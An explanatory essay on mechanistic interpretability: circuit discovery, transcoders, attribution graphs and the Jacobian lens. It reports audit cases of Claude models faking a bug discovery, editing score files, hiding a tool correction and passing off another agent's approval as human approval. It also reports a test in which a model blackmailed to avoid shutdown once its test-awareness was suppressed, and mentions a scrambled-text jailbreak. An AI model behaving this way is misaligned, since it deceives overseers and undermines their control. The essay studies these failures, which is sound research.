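An explanation can be scored by adding its length in bits to the surprise that remains, and a lower total is better. Suppose a network answers "yes" on all 64 of its possible inputs. To someone with no explanation, each answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the behaviour carries 64 bits of surprise. If it takes 10 bits to state that half of the inputs pass through a component that always produces a "yes", the total falls to 10 + 32 = 42 bits. A full explanation that takes 25 bits would reduce the total to 25. Listing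 the 64 answers would also remove all the surprise, but the list takes 64 bits, so the total would stay at 64.

This measures the unexplained part, which is 32 bits in the partial explanation. It also penalises explanations that succeed only because they are enormous, such as a dictionary with a separate feature for every activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a similar score for scientific explanations in general, which rises with the probability an explanation gives to the data and falls with the explanation's complexity.

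How much the unexplained part adds to the total surprise still depends on how often it matters. Each time an explanation fails to predict the mechanism in the opening example, the total rises by 10 nats, or about 14 bits. In a sample of a million tokens, the mechanism is active about once. Describing it would therefore lower the total only if the description took fewer than 14 bits, roughly the information in three random letters. By this measure, an explanation that leaves out the dangerous mechanism would usually be the better one. In a sample of a billion tokens, the omission adds about 14,000 bits, which is probably enough to justify describing the mechanism. Surprise accounting is therefore a better measure of how well an explanation covers common behaviour than of whether it is safe to rely on.

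ARC has a different proposal for rare failures, called mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers would explain a model's behaviour on a set of trusted inputs, then raise an alarm whenever a later output arises in a way the explanation does not cover. They would not need to know in advance what the unexplained part can do, only to notice when it was responsible for an output. But the method requires a good explanation of the ordinary behaviour, and harmless new situations could also set off the alarm.

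Such explanations are hard to find even for very small networks. In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC counts a model as understood if someone can use an explanation to estimate its accuracy from its weights as precisely as someone who uses the same amount of computation to run the model on random inputs. The largest model that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter model that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten, but did not fully understand it.

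These results make complete explanations of large models look very distant. They are weaker evidence about partial explanations, because ARC's standard is far more demanding than knowing what some components do. Researchers learned something about GPT-2 small by finding its indirect-object circuit, and the results on the 432-parameter model don't change that. But they did not learn enough to predict GPT-2 small's accuracy from its weights, which is closer to what a guarantee would require.

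### The difficulty of finding circuits

Finding an explanation can itself be infeasible. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied problems such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output, and proved that many of them are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of neurons arranged in layers. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve every case of these intractable problems in a reasonable time as networks grow. Many remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough, or if certain features of the network or the circuit are small. Williams and colleagues count this work among the significant critiques of mechanistic interpretability.

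Researchers can easily check whether a proposed circuit gives the right output on one input by running it. Finding the smallest such circuit is harder. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets of neurons. Computers can quickly find the shortest route on a map with even more possible routes, so the number of options alone doesn't make a problem intractable. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that no comparably fast method always works for these circuit problems.

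These results concern the hardest networks that could exist. Trained networks may be easier to analyze, especially if developers train them to have few connections. Researchers may also not need the smallest circuit. If they start with all 300 neurons and remove one at a time until the output changes, then after at most 300 tests they have a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that some modest searches of this kind are feasible. Methods such as edge attribution patching can also find useful circuits, without guaranteeing that they are the smallest.

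It is hard to guarantee what the unexplained part of a network does. A quick search may find no second mechanism outside a circuit even if one exists. Deliberate concealment makes guarantees harder still, because cryptographic theory shows that some behaviours can be infeasible to detect by inspecting the network.

### When a small residue has a small effect

Beckers and colleagues prove that if an approximation of the detailed model is never wrong by more than α, then a simple model that exactly describes the approximation is never wrong by more than kα about the original. Here k is the largest ratio between an error measured in the simple model's terms and the corresponding error in the detailed model's terms. Without a limit on k, a small α shows very little about the simple model's error, since the two measures of error may be unrelated.

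The Vienna example shows how such a limit works. The activation was (9, 3, 3, 1), its reconstruction was (9, 3, 3, 0), and the margin for Vienna over Salzburg was a third of the second number plus twice the fourth. If the activation changes by a distance of 1, this margin can change by at most

k = √((1/3)² + 2²) ≈ 2.03

The reconstruction gives a margin of 1, and the residue has a length of 1. From these facts alone, the true margin could be anywhere between −1.03 and 3.03, so the model could prefer either city. The residue would have to be shorter than 1/2.03, or about 0.49, to guarantee the answer.

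For Vienna over Berlin, the margin was half the first number, so k is 0.5. The reconstruction gives 4.5, and the true margin must be between 4 and 5. Here the same residue cannot change the answer, and people can know this without knowing anything else about it. The general condition is

k × (length of the residue) < margin given by the explained part

Researchers can measure the length of the residue on any input they have. For a guarantee about inputs they haven't seen, they need a limit that holds for all of them, and a sparse autoencoder's average error does not provide one. They also need a value of k that covers the rest of the network. If each of the ten remaining layers can at most double a change, the safe value of k is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, even if such changes usually shrink. The same problem weakened the compact proofs. The condition is therefore easiest to meet near the output, where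 few layers remain, or in networks whose layers cannot amplify changes much.

An average alone can limit how often the residue has a large effect. Suppose replacing activations with their reconstructions changes the model's predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.00001 nats per token. KL divergence is never negative, so a divergence of 10 nats or more can occur on at most one token in a million, since anything more frequent would push the average above 0.00001. The same reasoning doesn't work for the average change in loss, because improvements in some predictions can offset damage to others. The limit also holds only for the kind of text used to compute the average.

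Developers could also remove the residue, instead of limiting it, by running the model on the reconstruction of a layer's activations. Everything after that layer would then depend only on the features in the dictionary. But the model would predict text less well, as OpenAI found in a test on GPT-4, and features nobody can label would still affect its output.

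## Partial explanations of deployed language models

Circuit tracing, a method from the AI company Anthropic for following how a language model reaches one particular output, also starts by running the model on reconstructed activations. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* and apply it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. After replacing part of the model, they add the residue back as separate components with no description, so readers can see where the explanation stops.

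### Transcoders and error nodes

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. Much of the difficulty in tracing that computation comes from the MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer, because a single feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to address this. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers can then work with a few active features instead of thousands of neurons, and calculate how much one feature contributes to another.

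Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The matrices E and D are learned, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared error of ŷ, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoders gave these results:

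| | Research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the team ran the research model with all its MLPs replaced, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted with at least 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The figure does not apply to Haiku, whose reconstruction error was almost twice as large.

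A model whose answer differs from the original's half the time is a poor guide to the original. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore record the error y − ŷ for every MLP at every token and add it back as a constant. They also keep the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, fixed at their values from the original run. The resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

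Adding back the errors guarantees the exact match however bad the features are, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. Suppose an MLP's output is 10 and the features account for 8, so the error is 2. If a researcher suppresses an earlier feature and the features' contribution falls to 4, the local replacement model still adds the error of 2 and gives 6. The real MLP might give 3, because the part the features missed also depended on the input.

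The team draws an attribution graph from the local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of a connection is the activation of its source multiplied by a weight, and the strengths of the connections into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no incoming connections, so anyone tracing an output backwards has to stop at one.

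### One traced example

Ameisen and colleagues gave the research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it correctly completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths. Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing that word's first letter in the right position. These promote features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the probability of "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym that already has an N.

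Residue enters this account in several places:

- *MLP outputs.* Error nodes supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.
- *Attention.* The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph treats as fixed.
- *Pruning.* A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes and connections. Their default settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.
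- *Grouping.* Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merge them because only the initial D matters here, though the differences might matter in another text.

Some of what a graph leaves unexplained depends on how much researchers choose to prune it. Pruning makes the graph easier to understand, but the graph then explains less. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score, explained below, of 0.87. Pruning it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and pruning it to 27 lowered the score to 0.58.

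To test the account, the team reversed the sign of each group of features in the original model. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its first letter, as the graph predicts, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected "say DA_". These results are stronger evidence for the direction of the influences than for their size, because the researchers chose the range of layers where each change had the largest effect and kept the attention patterns fixed during the test.

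### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path computes the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Other paths estimate the sum, and include a feature for sums near 92. Together, the paths produce 95.

This explanation predicts what should happen if one part fails. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining digit twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The explanation correctly identified which digit would change but could not reliably predict its new value, so in the terms used earlier, it has depth but lacks precision.

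The team could also check its labels for addition features unusually well, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99 and it could plot each feature's activation on all of them. Some labels based on ordinary text were wrong. For example, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had looked like a feature for any sum ending in 5. Similar mistakes would be harder to notice for a feature related to refusing harmful requests, because nobody can list every possible case.

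The parallel paths fit an argument by the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They hold that language models combine very different mechanisms, and that simple rules of thumb can survive alongside more principled methods. If they are right, finding one genuine mechanism gives little reason to think it is the only one.

### Why relations are lost faster than parts

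*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example of a chain of features. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". A researcher who finds every feature except "Texas" cannot explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

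Suppose a method captures each step of a chain with a probability of 0.9, and that the steps are independent. The probability of capturing all ten steps of a ten-step chain is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

| Chance of capturing each step | Whole chain of 3 steps | Whole chain of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. A method that captures 90 per cent of the steps in a set of ten-step chains could capture 90 per cent of the chains whole and nothing of the others, or it could miss exactly one step in every chain and capture none whole. Real failures probably cluster to some extent, since transcoders do worse on unusual text.

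The same loss occurs in attribution graphs, even without any assumption about probability. If each node in a ten-step path gets 90 per cent of its input from the node before it and 10 per cent from an error node, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues have a score for each of these quantities. The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come directly from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. It would be 0.9 in this example. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output without starting at an error node, so it would be 0.35. The team compared cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones, trained separately for each layer, on the same prompt:

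| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs explain almost the same share of each node's input, but researchers can trace far more of the output back to the prompt in the cross-layer graph, probably because its paths are shorter. On a different prompt, about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the other. If every node lost the same share of its input, the scores in the table would imply paths of about 2.2 and 4.0 steps, which is close to those averages.

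Shorter paths can also misrepresent the model. On the prompt about capital cities, the layer-by-layer graph contained a long chain of features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another. The cross-layer graph reduced the Copenhagen features to a single early layer, so this interaction disappeared. If the interaction does occur in the original model, the shorter graph is easier to trace but less faithful.

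A high completeness score also cannot rule out that an error node decides the result, because the scores either ignore the sign of each influence or drop the negative ones. Suppose features contribute 4 and −3 to the margin for some answer, and an error node contributes −2. By absolute size, the features supply 7/9, or 78 per cent, of the input. But the features add up to 1, while the true margin is −1, so the error node changes which answer ranks higher.

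### How often the graphs give an answer

The Anthropic team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they describe only part of the mechanism. The estimate is informal, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which explanations were satisfying, but it indicates the method's reach better than the published examples do.

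One failure involved a jailbreak attempt in which someone asked Haiku for a program to search a computer for passwords, but scrambled the spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because people who attack models choose unusual inputs on purpose.

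Attribution graphs can also omit a cause even when there is no reconstruction error, because they show only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer instead of declining to answer, researchers need to know why the "unable to answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. Without a suitable comparison, a researcher would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

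More general tests gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The team also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer.

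Larger dictionaries reconstructed the research model's activations better but made predictions of the size of these later effects less accurate. The tests with planted features also showed that better reconstruction did not guarantee a better explanation.

### Explaining attention

Fixing the attention patterns can remove the most important part of an explanation. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt", but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made this prediction more likely.

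The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that was active just after the letter B in the question, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team investigated further and found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

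Attention is harder to break down than an MLP's output because it depends on two tokens at once. An attention head multiplies a *query* from one token by a *key* from another, and a higher product means more attention. With about 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for each head. Multiplying also increases the unexplained share. If features account for 90 per cent of both the query and the key, pairs of features account for only 81 per cent of the product, assuming that all contributions are positive. The rest involves the unexplained part of the query, the key or both.

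Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues explained attention patterns by interactions between features and added these explanations to attribution graphs, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, instead divides the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. A head attends strongly when a query and a key line up in one of these parts. Some parts represent categories of meaning, and others represent which things in a text belong together. Both methods address the original graphs' failure to explain attention patterns, but explaining more of the attention also makes a graph larger and harder to read.

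Other researchers can now make attribution graphs. Anthropic released open-source software for tracing circuits, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. The computing time rises quickly with the size of the model and the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours, about 18 times as long.

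A graph also explains only one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues would prefer a map that holds for every input, and the transcoder's weights provide fixed connections between features. But many of the strongest connections link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Giving more weight to features that are often active together makes the map easier to interpret but can hide cases where one feature consistently prevents another from activating.

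### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of a small part of a model's activations that has a large effect on its reasoning. The study draws on global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious and that a small selection of information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts their posture without their noticing. The researchers looked for a similar division in language models and took no position on whether models have experiences.

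Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ and h(final) is the activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in one affects the other, and the average covers 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token therefore has its own direction in the activations. The researchers define the *J-space* as all the activations that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can build with positive coefficients.

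The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance of the activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its share of the causal effect on some tasks is much larger. For example, to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet has to identify the animal without naming it. "Spider" appeared among the lens's top words in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

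They then built representations of such unspoken steps without using the lens, and split each into parts inside and outside the J-space. The part inside usually accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. On 90 questions, they swapped each part separately, for example replacing China with France. They also ran a similar test in which the model had to think of something in a category and name it.

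| Part exchanged | Unspoken step: answer changed as predicted | Naming: new item among the top five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 61% | 59% |
| Outside the J-space | 28% | 5% |

Much of the effect from outside the J-space seems to have passed through the J-space later. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values constant, the figure fell from 28 per cent to 6 per cent.

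The naming result needs some caution because the researchers rescaled both changes to the same size. The part inside the J-space held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance there, so before rescaling the part outside was between three and four times as long. The test therefore shows that the J-space directions have more effect per unit of length, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes in an ordinary run.

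Even so, these experiments are strong evidence against using variance as a measure of structural transparency. As in the invented Vienna example, a small part of the activation often determines the answer, but in these experiments the researchers had found that part and could describe it in words.

The other 90 per cent or more is still useful. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, Sonnet could still classify text and pick out answers from a passage, but it lost most of its ability to answer questions that required an unspoken reasoning step. Knowing the J-space would therefore help more in explaining this kind of reasoning than in explaining how the model reads a text.

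Two further experiments limit what people can conclude from a list of words. In one, Sonnet read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, but when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A word can therefore appear in the lens without affecting what the model is doing.

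In the other experiment, Sonnet continued passages whose lines had a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right place, which requires information about their length, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length directly, numbers appeared and affected the answer. A model could therefore have information or mechanisms related to deception even if no word like "deceive" appeared in the lens.

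### What researchers found in alignment audits

Developers audit new models for signs of deception and other unwanted behaviour, and describe the results in reports called system cards. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to cases from these audits. Four came from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

| What Opus 4.6 did | Words that appeared in the lens |
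|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in some code, then inserted one and planned to present it as a discovery | "panic", "fake" |
| Edited a file of scores instead of improving the system's performance | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without telling the user | "hiding", "secret" |
| Had another AI agent approve its action, then treated this as human approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

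In the case of the invented bug, "panic" appeared when Opus changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything about deception. This supports the interpretation that the model represented the bug as false and did not simply make a mistake. This evidence is useful because the right way to correct a model may depend on whether it was confused or dishonest.

These four cases do not show how well the lens would find an unnoticed problem, because the misbehaviour was already visible in what Opus did. They also do not show how often words like "fake" appear when a model is behaving well. The researchers did get revealing words from two models with planted faults, including one that, like the model in the earlier audit, was trained to exploit flaws in reward models.

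An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 gives stronger causal evidence. In a test scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Words such as "leverage" appeared in the lens as Sonnet read the emails, but so did "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that it recognised the scenario as artificial.

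The researchers removed the directions for words related to testing and ran the scenario 180 times, using six versions of the prompt. The share of runs in which Sonnet wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Sonnet attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, or about 7 per cent, up from none.

By the 3/n rule, no blackmail in 180 runs would suggest a rate below 1.7 per cent, but only under the same conditions, including that the model recognised it was in a test. The researchers changed this one condition and found a tendency they had missed by observing Sonnet's behaviour alone.

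From this result, they concluded only that recognising the test was one cause of Sonnet's good behaviour. There were other causes, since the model still refused to blackmail anyone in 167 of the 180 altered runs, often for ethical reasons. The exact rate of blackmail may depend on how they removed the directions, as results do in tests of circuits. Six versions of one scenario are also little evidence of how Sonnet would behave in other situations.

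The researchers acknowledge that the lens has a direction only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and that its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. They also do not claim that all strategic or harmful reasoning passes through the J-space. A model that had practised some harmful behaviour enough might carry it out automatically, as Sonnet did when it broke lines at the right width. This is a problem for anyone using the lens to show that a model is safe, because well-practised misbehaviour could be both common and hard to see.

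### Amodei's aim and his critics

In his 2025 essay, Amodei said that Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also expected that within 5 to 10 years it would become a sophisticated way to diagnose faults, like an MRI scan. He thought interpretability could be useful before it was complete, and wrote that every advance improves people's ability to look inside models and find their problems. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean that Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

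A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers that mechanistic interpretability was the wrong approach. They compared neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists do not try to predict by following every molecule. Because the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubted that anyone could explain its behaviour briefly enough for a person to grasp. An explanation that short would leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie. They preferred to study and change representations spread across many neurons without first working out the mechanism that connects them.

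The results on Haiku support their argument about unusual cases. Circuit tracing failed on a jailbreak because the text was unusual, and it gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Their argument about length is less convincing as an objection to partial explanations. On Craver and Kaplan's view, an explanation of why Haiku answered 95 only has to include what makes a difference to that answer. The experiment with the final 6 shows that a short account can correctly identify some of what makes that difference.

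The experiment on blackmail counts against the stronger claim that interpretability has produced almost no practical benefit. But it doesn't clearly favour Amodei's approach over the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The Jacobian lens finds directions that represent concepts and lets researchers change them, without tracing every step between the prompt and the output. That is close to the research Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted more of. The lens's success is evidence that people can learn something important from a network's internal representations, and weaker evidence that they need a detailed map of its circuits.

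Amodei's claim that progress comes in degrees fits these cases well. His 2027 goal is more demanding, because "reliably" and "most" describe a detection rate, and none of these cases provides one. To estimate it, researchers would have to repeat the hidden-objective audit on many models. Finding 5 out of 5 problems would be fairly good evidence that auditors could find more than half of such problems, since a method with a 50 per cent detection rate would find all five only 3 per cent of the time. Showing with similar confidence that they could find at least 95 per cent would require finding 59 out of 59.
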